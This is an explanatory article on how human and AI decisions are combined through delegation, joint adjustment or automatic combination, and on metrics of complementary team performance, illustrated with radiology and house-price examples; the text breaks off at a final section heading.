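# Combining Human and AI Decisions by Delegation or by Joint Adjustment

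## Two ways to combine a human's decision with an AI's

Human-AI collaboration is work in which at least one person and one artificial intelligence (AI) system pursue a common goal. Much of the research on it concerns decisions that either could make alone. For example, a radiologist can classify a scan, and so can an image model, a program that has learned from many labelled scans. Both people and programs can also price a house, grant a loan or judge whether a post breaks a website's rules. Using both requires a way to reach a single answer. Under delegation, each case goes to either the human or the AI, and the recipient's answer is final. Under joint adjustment, the human sees the AI's answer and may keep, replace or change it. In automatic combination, a formula merges the two answers without a person revising either.

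### The setting and the measure of success

Suppose the radiologist and the model sort scans into three classes: no tumour, benign tumour and malignant tumour. Each scan is a case, and a task is a set of $N$ cases. For case $i$, let $y_i$ be the correct answer, $h_i$ the human's answer alone, $a_i$ the AI's answer alone, and $t_i$ the team's final answer. The integration mechanism is the procedure that produces $t_i$. Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025) formalised this setting with slightly different symbols in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, assuming that the human and the AI can each answer every case independently.

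Nobody knows $y_i$ when the decision is made. A biopsy may reveal it a week later, or the patient's health may do so over the following years. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) point out in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* that a team that already knew the truth would have no use for the AI's prediction. Every mechanism must therefore rely on signs of who is likely to be right, and its decisions can only be scored later.

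The score is a loss, $\ell$, a number for how wrong an answer is, with zero for a perfect one. Averaging over all cases gives one figure for the human, one for the AI and one for the team:

$$L_H=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell(h_i,y_i),\qquad L_A=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell(a_i,y_i),\qquad L_T=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell(t_i,y_i).$$

If the loss is 1 for a wrong class and 0 for a right one, the average loss is the error rate. For house prices, the loss can be the gap in dollars between the estimate and the price. A hospital might count a missed malignant tumour as ten times as bad as a false alarm, and that choice can change which member has the lower average loss.

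Researchers call the usual standard of success complementary team performance. A team reaches it when its average loss is strictly lower than the human's alone and the AI's alone:

$$L_T<\min(L_H,L_A).$$

Suppose the radiologist alone gets 12 of 100 scans wrong and the model alone gets 10 wrong. A team that makes 11 errors improves on the radiologist but fails the test, because the model alone does better. A team that makes 9 errors passes. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026) uses "augmentation" to mean that people perform better with AI assistance than without it, and "strong complementarity" to mean that the combination outperforms both members.

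The inequality compares averages, so a team can satisfy it and still do worse than one of its members on many individual scans. It is also relative, and Ferrario and colleagues observe that an unskilled human and an inaccurate AI can satisfy it by doing less badly together than either does alone. They also observe that a gain over the whole data set can hide a failure in a subgroup. The inequality also leaves out the resources the collaboration uses, which matters when comparing mechanisms because some take far more of the radiologist's time than others.

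Checking the inequality also takes more data than a team produces in its normal work. Under delegation, the radiologist never reads the scans that went to the model, so $h_i$ for those scans is only the answer the radiologist would have given. Under joint adjustment, a radiologist who sees the model's answer from the start may never form an independent one. To know $L_H$, someone has to collect answers from people working without AI, on the same or comparable cases.

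### Delegation

A scan arrives, and a person or a program assigns it. If it goes to the radiologist, the radiologist reads it in the ordinary way, with no need of the model's opinion, and signs the report. If it goes to the model, no person has to look at it. Let $d_i=1$ when the human gets case $i$ and $d_i=0$ when the AI does. Then

$$t_i=\begin{cases}h_i & \text{if } d_i=1,\\ a_i & \text{if } d_i=0.\end{cases}$$

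If the radiologist would label a scan malignant and the model would label it tumour-free, the team's answer is the label from whichever of them is assigned the scan.

Delegation is attractive because it saves human work. If the AI decides 70 of 100 scans, the radiologist has to read only 30. The review *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* describes "gate-keeper" designs in which the AI clears very-low-risk examinations and radiologists read the rest. The share of examinations that radiologists no longer had to read ranged from 20% to 70%. In some designs, the clinic also recalls the women with the highest AI scores for further tests without a radiologist's reading. Online platforms divide content moderation in a similar way. A model detects the obviously prohibited posts, and people who know the cultural context review the ambiguous ones.

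The AI, the human or a separate rule can determine each assignment, and this choice affects the workload and the knowledge each assignment is based on.

When the AI delegates, it processes every scan and computes an answer and a confidence level. It sends scans with confidence below a threshold to the radiologist, who spends no time deciding who handles which scan.

When the human delegates, the radiologist opens a scan, forms an impression and then either answers or hands the case over. The radiologist has to at least glance at every scan and estimate both their own chance of being right and the model's. Delegating whole categories of cases can avoid some of the glancing. In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon describes radiologists who know which pathologies an AI reads well, hand those over with confidence and step in on the others. In *Cognitive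 Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues report experiments with delegation from AI to human and from human to AI.

A separate rule, rather than the radiologist or the AI, can also assign the scans. A hospital can write the rule by hand, such as one that sends every scan of a patient with an implant to the radiologist. It can also train a second program on past cases to predict whether the radiologist or the AI will do better, which is called a learned deferral rule. This approach overlaps with delegation by the AI, because a threshold on the model's confidence is itself a simple rule. In practice, one wants to know whether the assignment uses the model's confidence, the radiologist's self-knowledge, or a record of how both have done on similar scans.

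### Joint adjustment

Under joint adjustment, the radiologist reads every scan, can see the model's answer, and signs every report. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) call this workflow AI assistance in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* and describe it as by far the most popular.

Studies differ in when the person sees the AI's answer. In their own experiments, Hemmer and colleagues had participants answer each case first, then showed them the AI's answer and asked for a final decision. This order records an independent $h_i$. In two of the studies in the breast-screening review, radiologists could call up the AI's output during the routine reading, as a score and a heat map (a coloured overlay on the image). The output could therefore influence their first impression.

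The final answer can differ from both of the original ones. Hemmer and colleagues give the example of a radiologist who suspects a malignant cancer while the AI finds none. The radiologist learns which regions of the image influenced the AI's answer, considers this along with the patient's history, and concludes that the growth is benign. In the notation above, $t_i$ can be any answer the task allows. Ferrario and colleagues use the word "reliance" only for the narrower arrangement in which the output always equals one of the two individual predictions.

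The radiologist still reads all 100 scans and spends extra time on the model's output, though a good suggestion may speed up some of the readings. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022), a study of content moderation, describes assisted decision-making as hard to scale, because people have to make each decision, and as a method mostly for high-stakes decisions.

In return for the extra labour, the hospital gets a person who answers for every report. Holstein and Satzger (2025), in *Development of Mental Models in Human-AI Collaboration*, classify set-ups by whether the team integrates the two decisions or delegates to one member, and separately by who holds the final authority. They consider every combination workable but concentrate on those in which the human has final authority, because these fit the human oversight that the European Union's AI Act requires.

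### Automatic combination

Here the radiologist and the model each read every scan without seeing the other's answer, and a fixed formula combines their answers into $t_i$. The simplest formulas are voting rules. Some screening designs use an either-positive rule, under which the clinic recalls the woman if either the AI or the radiologist calls the scan abnormal.

More elaborate formulas take account of how each member has done in the past. Nalisnick and colleagues describe one, by Kerrigan and co-workers, that takes a single label from the human and a probability for every class from the model. It also needs a table of the human's past answers. Write $c_{y,h}$ for the share of past cases of true class $y$ to which the human gave label $h$, and $f_y$ for the model's probability that the present case belongs to class $y$. Bayes' rule then gives the combined probability

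$$p(y\mid h,f)=\frac{c_{y,h}\,f_y}{\sum_{y'}c_{y',h}\,f_{y'}}.$$

In an invented example, the model gives 50% to no tumour, 40% to benign and 10% to malignant, so its own answer is "no tumour". The radiologist says "malignant", a label this radiologist has given in the past to 5% of tumour-free scans, 30% of benign ones and 85% of malignant ones. Multiplying the model's probability for each class by the radiologist's rate for that class gives 0.025, 0.12 and 0.085, and dividing each product by their sum gives about 11%, 52% and 37%. The combined answer is "benign", which neither the model nor the radiologist chose. The calculation assumes that, among scans of the same true class, the radiologist's label is independent of the model's output, which is false if the same blurry images mislead both.

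The radiologist reads each scan in full once, which is as much work as they would do without the AI. They no longer make the final decision, so they lose the chance to notice that the model has misread something.

Clinics often use these mechanisms in sequence, so understanding a phrase like "AI-assisted reading" requires knowing who sees what at each stage. In *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results*, one workflow counts the AI's opinion as the second reading if it agrees with the first radiologist's, and sends the mammogram to a second human reader if it doesn't. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, two people read every mammogram and a third settled their disagreements, all without seeing the AI's opinion. If they decided against recall but the AI favoured it, a panel of senior readers reviewed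 the mammogram with the regions the AI had marked. That last step is joint adjustment, and it adds human work to the ordinary reading. Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider 'division of labor'* reports a proposal by Rajpurkar and Topol to combine the mechanisms by sending some images to the AI, others to radiologists, and the rest to both.

### The labels "ex ante" and "ex post"

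Delegation is also called ex-ante integration, and joint adjustment is called ex-post integration. The names refer to timing. In delegation, the choice of who answers comes before any comparison of the two answers, while joint adjustment begins once the AI's answer is available. The names are loose, since a model that delegates when its confidence is low has usually computed an answer already.

Researchers also use "ex ante" and "ex post" in other senses. In *Enhancing AI Use*, Taudien, Fügener and colleagues study people who allocate tasks between themselves and an AI. Their "ex-ante" information is the AI's estimated likelihood of being correct, which people see before they choose whether to delegate, and their "ex-post" information is whether the AI was correct, which people see after choosing. Both kinds of information are part of delegation. Hemmer and colleagues use "ex ante" to describe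 revealing the AI's decision, and Ferrario and colleagues call complementarity an "ex post construct" because one can measure it only against a known truth.

### Why the two answers differ

Choosing between the radiologist's answer and the model's can lower the loss only if the two differ on some scans. Hemmer and colleagues attribute such differences to either information asymmetry, where the human and the AI start from different information, or capability asymmetry, where they process the same information with different abilities.

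The model in the example works from the pixels of the image, while the radiologist may also have talked to the patient and read the medical record. Some of what people know is too rare to appear in any data set. The standard illustration is the psychologist Paul Meehl's "broken leg" case, in which a formula may predict well whether a man will go to the cinema tonight, but an observer who knows that he has just broken his leg should overrule it. *Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the same paper, also cites this case. The machine can also have information that the person lacks, as when a driving assistant uses laser measurements that the driver cannot see.

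*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) expresses the overlap between the human's information and the AI's as a coefficient, the share of the AI's information that is redundant given the human's expertise. It ranges from zero, when the human and the AI draw on separate evidence, to one, when the AI has nothing to add to what the human already knows.

A person and a model differ in ability even when they look at the same image. A model needs a great deal of training data to learn statistical relationships, but it can detect variations too small for a person to notice. People can handle a new kind of task after a few trials, drawing on general beliefs about the physical and social world. On the same scan, a radiologist may have better information because they know the patient's history, while the model may have greater ability because it has learned from far more images. Either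 advantage may outweigh the other. A hospital can reduce the difference in information by giving the model the medical record. The difference in ability is harder to reduce, but it may be worth keeping because it gives the team a chance to choose the better of two answers or, sometimes, to work out a new one.

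## Gains from choosing the better answer and gains from a new answer

A team can lower its loss by using the better of the two individual answers on each case, or by finding an answer that is better than both. Hemmer and colleagues measure these two gains separately, and for each they distinguish the potential (the gain available) from the effect (the gain the team actually makes).

### The gain available

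Let $\ell^H_i$, $\ell^A_i$ and $\ell^T_i$ be the losses of the human's, the AI's and the team's answers on case $i$. Hemmer and colleagues measure everything from the member with the lower average loss. The total potential is that member's whole average loss, because a team that answered every case perfectly would remove all of it:

$$P=\min(L_H,L_A).$$

Suppose this member is the AI. (If it is the human, $H$ and $A$ swap places in the formulas.) The human may still have the better answer on some cases. The inherent potential averages those advantages over the whole task:

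$$P_{\text{inh}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max(0,\ \ell^A_i-\ell^H_i).$$

The collaborative potential is the average loss that would remain if the team used the better individual answer every time:

$$P_{\text{coll}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min(\ell^H_i,\ \ell^A_i).$$

The two parts add up to the total $P$. In any case $i$ where the human's answer is better, the parts are $\ell^A_i-\ell^H_i$ and $\ell^H_i$. In every other case, they are $0$ and $\ell^A_i$. The sum is $\ell^A_i$ either way, and averaging over all cases gives $L_A$, which is $P$.

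Hemmer and colleagues illustrate this with 25 cases, each with one correct answer, and count errors instead of averaging them. The AI gets 13 cases wrong, the human gets 15 wrong, and both are wrong on 5. The human is therefore right on 8 of the AI's 13 errors, the AI is right on 10 of the human's 15, and both are right on the remaining 2 cases. The total potential is 13, the AI's number of errors. The team could remove 8 of these errors by taking the human's answer, so those 8 are the inherent potential. Removing the other 5, the collaborative potential, would require an answer that neither member gave.

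When the radiologist and the model are both wrong, the difficulty of finding the right answer depends partly on how many answers the task allows. With three classes of scan, they can give different wrong answers, and the disagreement at least gives the radiologist a reason to look again. With only two possible answers, such as whether or not to recall a woman for more tests, they must have given the same wrong answer, so the radiologist would have to overturn a judgment that matches the model's.

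### The gain a team makes

The total effect is the better member's average loss minus the team's:

$$E=\min(L_H,L_A)-L_T.$$

It is positive exactly when the team achieves complementary team performance. Hemmer and colleagues define its two parts with lists of conditions, which shorten to the following formulas when the AI is the better member:

$$E_{\text{inh}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max\bigl(0,\ \ell^A_i-\max(\ell^H_i,\ell^T_i)\bigr),$$

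$$E_{\text{coll}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Bigl[\max\bigl(0,\ \min(\ell^H_i,\ell^A_i)-\ell^T_i\bigr)-\max\bigl(0,\ \ell^T_i-\ell^A_i\bigr)\Bigr].$$

The inherent effect is the share of the human's advantage that remains in the final answer. The collaborative effect adds any amount by which the team beats both members and subtracts any amount by which it does worse than the AI.

The table applies the formulas to five invented house valuations, in thousands of dollars. Each house has a true price of 700, and the loss is the distance from that price. The AI performs better than the human over the whole task.

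| AI's estimate | Human's estimate | Team's answer | Inherent effect | Collaborative effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 760 | 775 | 25 | 0 |
| 800 | 640 | 720 | 40 | 40 |
| 800 | 760 | 830 | 0 | −30 |
| 760 | 600 | 715 | 0 | 45 |
| 760 | 600 | 620 | 0 | −20 |

For the first house, the human's estimate is 40 closer to the truth than the AI's, and the team's is 25 closer than the AI's. For the second, one estimate is too high and the other too low, and a compromise is closer to the truth than either. For the last house, the team's answer is better than the human's but 20 worse than the AI's, and the formula includes that shortfall in the collaborative effect.

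The two effects always add up to the AI's loss minus the team's. If the team does worse than the AI, the inherent effect is zero and the collaborative effect is the whole shortfall. If the human's loss is lower than the AI's and the team's loss falls between them, the whole gain is inherent. If the team does better than both, the drop from the AI's loss to that of the better individual answer is inherent, and the rest of the gain is collaborative.

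Hemmer and colleagues continue their 25-case example with a team that makes 9 errors. Its effect is $13-9=4$, or 31% of the potential. The team takes the human's correct answer on 3 of the 8 cases where only the human was right, which gives an inherent effect of 3. It also finds the correct answer on 3 of the 5 cases that both members got wrong, but gets 2 cases wrong that the AI alone had right, so the collaborative effect is $3-2=1$.

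### Across-case and within-case complementarity

Rastogi, Leqi and colleagues (2023), in *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making*, draw a distinction that sounds similar but concerns how much each member contributes to an answer. They treat the team's answer as a weighted average of the two individual ones,

$$t_i=w_i h_i+(1-w_i)\,a_i,\qquad 0\le w_i\le 1,$$

and look for the weights that give the best results. Delegation is the special case in which every weight is 0 or 1.

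Across-case complementarity is the variance of the human's weight, which is high when the human decides some cases and the AI decides others. Within-case complementarity is high when both contribute to the same answer. With $\bar w$ for the average weight,

$$c_{\text{across}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(w_i-\bar w)^2,\qquad c_{\text{within}}=1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(2w_i-1)^2.$$

If the human's weights on four cases are 0, 0, 1 and 1, the across-case figure is 0.25, its maximum, and the within-case figure is 0. If all four weights are 0.3, the figures are 0 and 0.84. Expanding the square gives

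$$c_{\text{within}}=4\bar w(1-\bar w)-4\,c_{\text{across}},$$

so for a given average weight, more of one means less of the other. The two figures describe a range of arrangements, from dividing up the cases to sharing each one.

These figures measure weights, unlike the inherent and collaborative effects, which measure losses. The team's answers for the first and fourth houses in the table are both weighted averages and within-case combinations, but their gains differ in kind. For the first house, the team's answer is 775, with a weight of 0.625 on the human, and the whole gain is inherent. For the fourth, its answer is 715, and the whole gain is collaborative. Some answers are not weighted averages, such as the 830 for the third house, which is higher than both estimates.

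Rastogi and colleagues calculate the best possible weights, which requires knowing the outcomes, while Hemmer and colleagues can also score what a real team did. In one simulation, Rastogi and colleagues generated outcomes from ten features plus random noise. Two linear models represented the human and the AI, and each used only some of the features. When the models shared no features, the best weights tended to blend their answers on each case. As the number of shared features rose to eight, the best weights moved towards giving each case to one model. This suggests that blending answers helps less when the two members have much the same information, although a linear model is a poor guide to how a person would use the AI's answer.

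### Potential that no team can realize

The potentials are upper limits, and they include some error that no one could remove. Suppose two houses look identical in every photograph and record, but one owner asks \$680,000 and the other \$720,000. Any method that gives both houses the same estimate will be off by at least \$20,000 on average. Rastogi and colleagues use the standard term "aleatoric uncertainty" for this kind of randomness, which better information or skill cannot remove. The collaborative potential includes it because Hemmer and colleagues compare every answer with a perfect one. In their house-price experiment, the collaborative potential was more than \$100,000 of a total of \$163,080, and the formulas do not show how much of that any team could have removed.

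The inherent potential has a similar weakness. Suppose an AI gets 10 of 100 yes-or-no cases wrong, and the human answers by tossing a coin. The coin will be right on about 5 of the AI's 10 errors, so the inherent potential is about 5. No team can achieve this gain, because the coin tosses give no information about which cases those are. Real people have some knowledge of the cases, but some of their correct answers are also lucky guesses. A large inherent potential is therefore a reason to look for signs of who is right on each case, but it doesn't guarantee that such signs exist.

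The total potential also grows as the better member gets worse. A hospital could raise the potential by replacing a good model with a bad one, without making a useful collaboration more likely.

### Gains and mistakes that the net effect hides

The collaborative effect is a net figure. A value of 1 could come from 3 new correct answers and 2 spoiled ones, as in the 25-case example, or from 1 new correct answer and no spoiled ones. A team can therefore find some better answers even when its net effect is negative. In all four conditions of Hemmer and colleagues' house-price and image experiments, the net effect was negative, but the teams beat both individual answers on some cases.

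The name is also misleading because a team can have a negative collaborative effect even when nobody revises an answer. Suppose a delegation rule assigns each of the 25 cases to the human or the AI. It sends the human 6 of the 8 cases that only the human gets right, but also 3 of the 10 that only the AI gets right. The team makes $13-6+3=10$ errors, with an inherent effect of 6 and a collaborative effect of −3. The rule picked the wrong member 5 times. The 3 cases it should have left to the AI reduce the collaborative effect, while the 2 it should have sent to the human appear only as unused inherent potential.

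This uneven treatment comes from measuring everything against the better member, and it matters most when the two members are about equally good. Suppose the human and the AI each get 15 of 100 cases wrong, including 5 that both get wrong. The team avoids all 10 errors that only the human makes and 6 of the 10 that only the AI makes, so it makes 9 errors. The gain of 6 is entirely inherent when measured from the AI, but when measured from the human it is an inherent effect of 10 and a collaborative effect of −4. The formulas use the AI as the reference in a tie, but one more error by the AI could change the reference and therefore the split. Anyone comparing two designs would learn more from separate counts of new correct answers, good answers chosen and good answers passed over.

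### Reliability and cost

Ferrario and colleagues question complementarity as a goal as well as a measurement. One of their objections is that the theory behind it explains why the human and the AI give different answers, by pointing to differences in information and ability, but does not explain how a team compares and reconciles those answers. It is therefore little help in predicting which way of working together will produce a gain. They add that researchers know little about how long a gain lasts once a company updates the AI or the people using it learn.

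A good collaboration can fail the complementarity test. If the AI makes no errors, the total potential is zero, so no team can do strictly better than the AI, yet a person who always follows it will be right every time. Poor teams can also pass, so complementarity is neither necessary nor sufficient for a reliable result.

Ferrario and colleagues propose treating past complementarity as one piece of evidence that a collaboration is reliable. They draw on computational reliabilism, the view that a person is justified in accepting a computed result if the process that produced it usually gives adequate results. A patient deciding whether to accept a diagnosis from a radiologist and a model would want to know whether the pair does better than either alone, but would also have reason to ask how the hospital validated the model, trains its staff and monitors mistakes. Ferrario and colleagues advise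 regulators not to require complementarity, because institutions would then optimize a relative score while the reliability of the whole process remained unclear.

To account for the cost of a gain, they subtract it:

$$E_{\text{net}}=E-\lambda c.$$

Here $c$ is the amount of resources the collaboration uses, for example minutes of work, and $\lambda$ is the smallest reduction in loss that the institution demands per unit of $c$. They apply the formula only when $E$ is positive.

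Counting human time can change which mechanism looks better. In an invented example, a model alone makes 100 errors on 1,000 scans, and a radiologist needs two minutes per scan. Joint adjustment reduces the errors to 90 and takes 2,000 minutes. Delegation sends the radiologist 300 scans, reduces the errors to 94 and takes 600 minutes. If the hospital wants at least one fewer error for every 250 minutes, $\lambda=0.004$ errors per minute. The net gain, which is the number of errors avoided minus $\lambda$ times the minutes spent, is $10-8=2$ for joint adjustment and $6-2.4=3.6$ for delegation. A hospital that accepted one fewer error per 1,000 minutes would have net gains of 8 and 5.4, and would prefer joint adjustment. Ferrario and colleagues accept that institutions may reasonably choose different values of $\lambda$, but say that a claim of efficient complementarity is hard to interpret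 without the value used.

### A stricter benchmark

The usual test compares the team with whichever member is better on average. Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, compares it with the better individual answer on each case:

$$\Psi=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min(\ell^H_i,\ell^A_i)-L_T.$$

The first term is the collaborative potential, so a team passes this test only if its average loss is lower than the collaborative potential. The two tests are related by

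$$E=P_{\text{inh}}+\Psi.$$

The two thus differ in strictness by exactly the inherent potential. They agree only when it is zero, meaning that one member is at least as good as the other on every case. In the 25-case example, counting errors, $\Psi=5-9=-4$. The team makes 4 fewer errors than the AI, but 4 more than if it had always chosen the better individual answer.

Ferrario gives an example in which the human and the AI each have an average loss of 2, the team has an average loss of 1, and choosing the better answer in every case would give a loss of 0. For instance, the human's losses on two cases could be 0 and 4, the AI's 4 and 0, and the team's 1 and 1. The team passes the usual test, although a better answer was available in both cases. In another example, the team chooses the better answer every time. It easily passes the usual test but scores zero on the stricter one. No form of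 delegation can score above zero on the stricter test, because delegation never produces a new answer.

Ferrario considers both benchmarks legitimate and recommends the stricter one where errors on single cases matter, as in medicine and the courts. However, a hospital can only choose between the radiologist, the model and some way of combining them, because nobody knows at the time which answer is better on a given scan. The usual test suits that choice. The stricter test is useful for checking whether a team has done more than choose well between the human's and the model's answers.

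Even a new answer may not beat the better of the two individual answers. Suppose a tumour is malignant, and the human puts the chance of malignancy at 60% and the AI at 80%. Any average of the two is below 80%, so the AI's own answer is at least as good. Ferrario proves that the better individual answer is always at least as good in two-class tasks if the combined probability stays between the two individual ones and the loss never falls as the probability of the true class falls. To beat the AI here, the team has to go above 80%, for example to 90% on the grounds that the two sources agree. This helps when both favour the correct class and hurts when both favour the wrong one. In Ferrario's simulations, a few harmful cases could outweigh many gains. With house prices, an average can beat both estimates, because they can err on opposite sides of the true price.

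With three classes, whether there is a collaborative gain can depend on the loss. Suppose the human gives 50% to no tumour, 40% to benign and 10% to malignant, while the AI gives 10%, 40% and 50%. The average is 30%, 40% and 30%, so the team chooses benign, which neither member would have chosen. If the tumour is benign, the team has a new correct answer and a collaborative gain under the error rate. There is no gain under cross-entropy, a common loss that depends only on the probability given to the true class, because the human, the AI and the team all give benign 40%.

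## Why delegation cannot beat the better answer on a case

If a radiologist and a model would both misread a scan, delegating the case to either one cannot correct the error, as Hemmer and colleagues point out. When the answer is a number, such as a house price, delegation can at best match the estimate closer to the true value. This limit follows from three assumptions, each of which can fail.

### The argument

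The assumptions are:

1. On every case, the team's final answer is either the human's answer or the AI's.
2. The human and the AI each give the same answer in the team as they would give alone.
3. The loss on a case depends only on the final answer and the correct one.

As before, $d_i=1$ if the human gets case $i$ and $d_i=0$ if the AI does. The team's loss on the case is then the loss of whoever gets it:

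$$\ell^T_i=d_i\,\ell^H_i+(1-d_i)\,\ell^A_i\ \ge\ \min(\ell^H_i,\ell^A_i).$$

Averaging over all cases gives $L_T\ge P_{\text{coll}}$, because the collaborative potential is the average of the smaller loss on each case. Suppose the AI is the better member on average, so that $L_A=P_{\text{inh}}+P_{\text{coll}}$. The team's gain is then at most the inherent potential:

$$E=L_A-L_T\ \le\ L_A-P_{\text{coll}}=P_{\text{inh}}.$$

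The collaborative effect can't be positive either. Its formula adds the amounts by which the team beats both members on a case, and under delegation these are all zero. Only the subtracted part remains:

$$E_{\text{coll}}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max(0,\ \ell^T_i-\ell^A_i)\ \le\ 0.$$

It equals zero if the human does at least as well as the AI on every case the human is assigned, and it is negative otherwise. If the human is better on average, the same steps work with $H$ and $A$ swapped.

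### Delegation can still beat both members on average

The limit applies to each case separately, and the usual test of a team compares averages. Under the same assumptions, the gain over the AI is

$$E=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}d_i\,(\ell^A_i-\ell^H_i).$$

This is positive whenever the human's advantages on the cases they receive add up to more than their disadvantages.

*Human-Algorithm Collaboration* (Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi, 2022) gives an example in which doctors and an algorithm grade disease severity from two equally common kinds of patient record. The doctors' average loss is 1.15 on the first kind and 0.35 on the second, or 0.75 overall. The algorithm's average loss is 0.2 on the first and 0.8 on the second, or 0.5 overall. Sending the first kind to the algorithm and the second to the doctors would reduce the overall loss to 0.275, well below what either achieves alone,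 but the team would do no better than its better member on either kind.

*Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (2025), a theoretical study of how to build a model that people will delegate to, points out that optimal delegation never does worse than the person or the model alone. This is because the person could delegate every case or none, and an optimal chooser will split the cases between them only if that does better.

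The limit restricts who can benefit. Donahue and colleagues prove that if a team's loss on every kind of case lies between the human's and the AI's, the team cannot beat both of them on average and also beat the unaided human on every kind of case. Under delegation, the human gives the same answers on the cases they keep as they would have given alone. Only delegating everything could therefore improve every case, and the team would then do as well as the AI, not better.

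In practice, joint adjustment can gain much less than the inherent potential, which is the limit on what delegation can gain. In the house-price experiment by Hemmer and colleagues, the AI's average error was \$163,080. Participants who also saw a photograph of each house reduced it to \$148,009 by revising the AI's estimates, but always using the better of the two estimates would have reduced it to \$101,110. In one condition of the image experiment, which used an AI trained to do well on images people find hard, participants cut the error rate from 26.7% to 14.6%, while always using the better answer would have cut it to 1.9%. No real delegation rule could reach these limits, though, because none could assign every case correctly.

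### How a new answer can be better

Suppose the human values a house at \$500,000, the AI values it at \$700,000, and the true price is \$620,000. The human is off by \$120,000 and the AI by \$80,000. The average of their estimates, \$600,000, is off by only \$20,000. Delegation must use one of the two original estimates, so it would be off by at least \$80,000.

The average beats both of these estimates whenever the true price is between \$550,000 and \$650,000. If the house were worth \$680,000, the AI's estimate would be off by \$20,000 and the average by \$80,000.

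An answer can lie between two predictions without its loss lying between their losses. In this example, the \$600,000 estimate lies between the two original estimates, but its loss is smaller than either of theirs. Donahue and colleagues assume in their model that the team's loss on each case lies between its members' losses, and describe this as the result of interpolating between the two predictions. That assumption is true of delegation, but not of averaging in general.

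When the answers are categories, a new answer can come from an option that both members consider plausible but neither ranks first. Suppose a patient has one of three conditions, A, B or C, and the human and the AI give them these probabilities:

| Condition | Human | AI | Average | Multiplied and rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 5% | 27.5% | 9.9% |
| B | 45% | 45% | 45% | 80.2% |
| C | 5% | 50% | 27.5% | 9.9% |

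Alone, the human would choose A and the AI would choose C. But the human's evidence almost rules out C, and the AI's almost rules out A. B is the only condition that fits both sets of evidence.

The last column comes from a rule that Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, propose for revising one's degrees of belief after learning someone else's. If $p(y)$ and $q(y)$ are the two probabilities for option $y$, the combined probability is

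$$r(y)=\frac{p(y)\,q(y)}{\sum_{y'}p(y')\,q(y')}.$$

For B, the product is $0.45\times0.45=0.2025$. For A and for C it is $0.025$. Dividing by the sum, $0.2525$, gives B about 80%.

An average always lies between the two probabilities, so it leaves B at 45%. Multiplying can give a result higher than both, which Easwaran and colleagues call "synergy" and defend as a reasonable response to two opinions that support each other. Pettigrew and Weisberg (2024), in *Updating on the evidence of others*, discuss an earlier result that helps explain synergy. According to that result, multiplying opinions about an objective chance in effect adds the other person's evidence to one's own.

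If the 80% figure is right, a team that answers B succeeds on about 80% of patients like this one. The human and the AI are each right about 10% of the time, so even a delegation rule that picked the correct answer whenever either was right would succeed only about 20% of the time.

The calculation depends on two conditions. The human's and the AI's evidence must be independent among patients with the same condition, and A, B and C must be equally common to begin with. If they aren't equally common, Bayes' rule requires dividing each product by the option's starting probability, $\pi(y)$:

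$$r(y)\ \propto\ \frac{p(y)\,q(y)}{\pi(y)}.$$

Suppose 80% of such patients have B, 10% have A and 10% have C. Then the human and the AI have each lowered the probability of B from 80% to 45%. Because both sets of evidence count against B, the combined probability of B is only about 34%, slightly higher than the 33% each for A and C.

People sometimes find new answers too. For 3 of the 15 houses in Hemmer and colleagues' experiment, the team's error, averaged over participants, was lower than both the human's and the AI's. Participants could have produced this result by each keeping the better of the two estimates, so it isn't conclusive evidence of new answers. The image experiment provides more direct evidence, because on three of the images, individual participants gave a correct final answer after both they and the AI had been wrong.

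### Answers that change with the assignment

The argument assumes that people work the same way under delegation as they would without the AI. But a radiologist with 30 scans to read instead of 100 can spend longer on each, and may find a tumour that the model missed and that they would have missed if rushed. The team's answer is then better than the answer either member would have given alone, so delegation can have a positive collaborative effect.

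Extra time also lets people look for more evidence. Rastogi and colleagues give the example of call screeners who handle reports of child maltreatment. A model may only be able to use the information it already has to recommend whether to investigate, while a screener can phone other people involved in the case.

Delegation can also make people's answers worse. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 259 clinicians, who failed to give 31% of needed treatments without AI and 42% when the AI explicitly left the decision to them. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021), people's accuracy on deferred wildlife photographs depended on what they learned about the AI's decision to defer.

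One way to repair the argument is to let $h_i$ stand for the answer the human gives when assigned the case. The team still can't beat the better of that answer and the AI's. But the usual test compares the team with a human working without AI, and the repaired argument limits the gain over that human only if delegation doesn't change the quality of the human's work.

People's answers vary even without delegation. Rastogi and colleagues note that the same person may judge the same case differently at another time of day. If the assignment does not affect this variation, the limit still holds on average over repeated judgments. On a single occasion, though, the person may happen to give a better answer than either recorded one.

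Engineers can also change the AI's answers by designing it for delegation. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* compares the model that is most accurate alone with one built for the cases people will hand over. The second model can be less accurate alone, but a team does at least as well with it as with the first, and sometimes far better. The team still can't beat the better of the human's and the new model's answers on any case, but it may beat both the human and the old model.

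### Losses that depend on more than the answer

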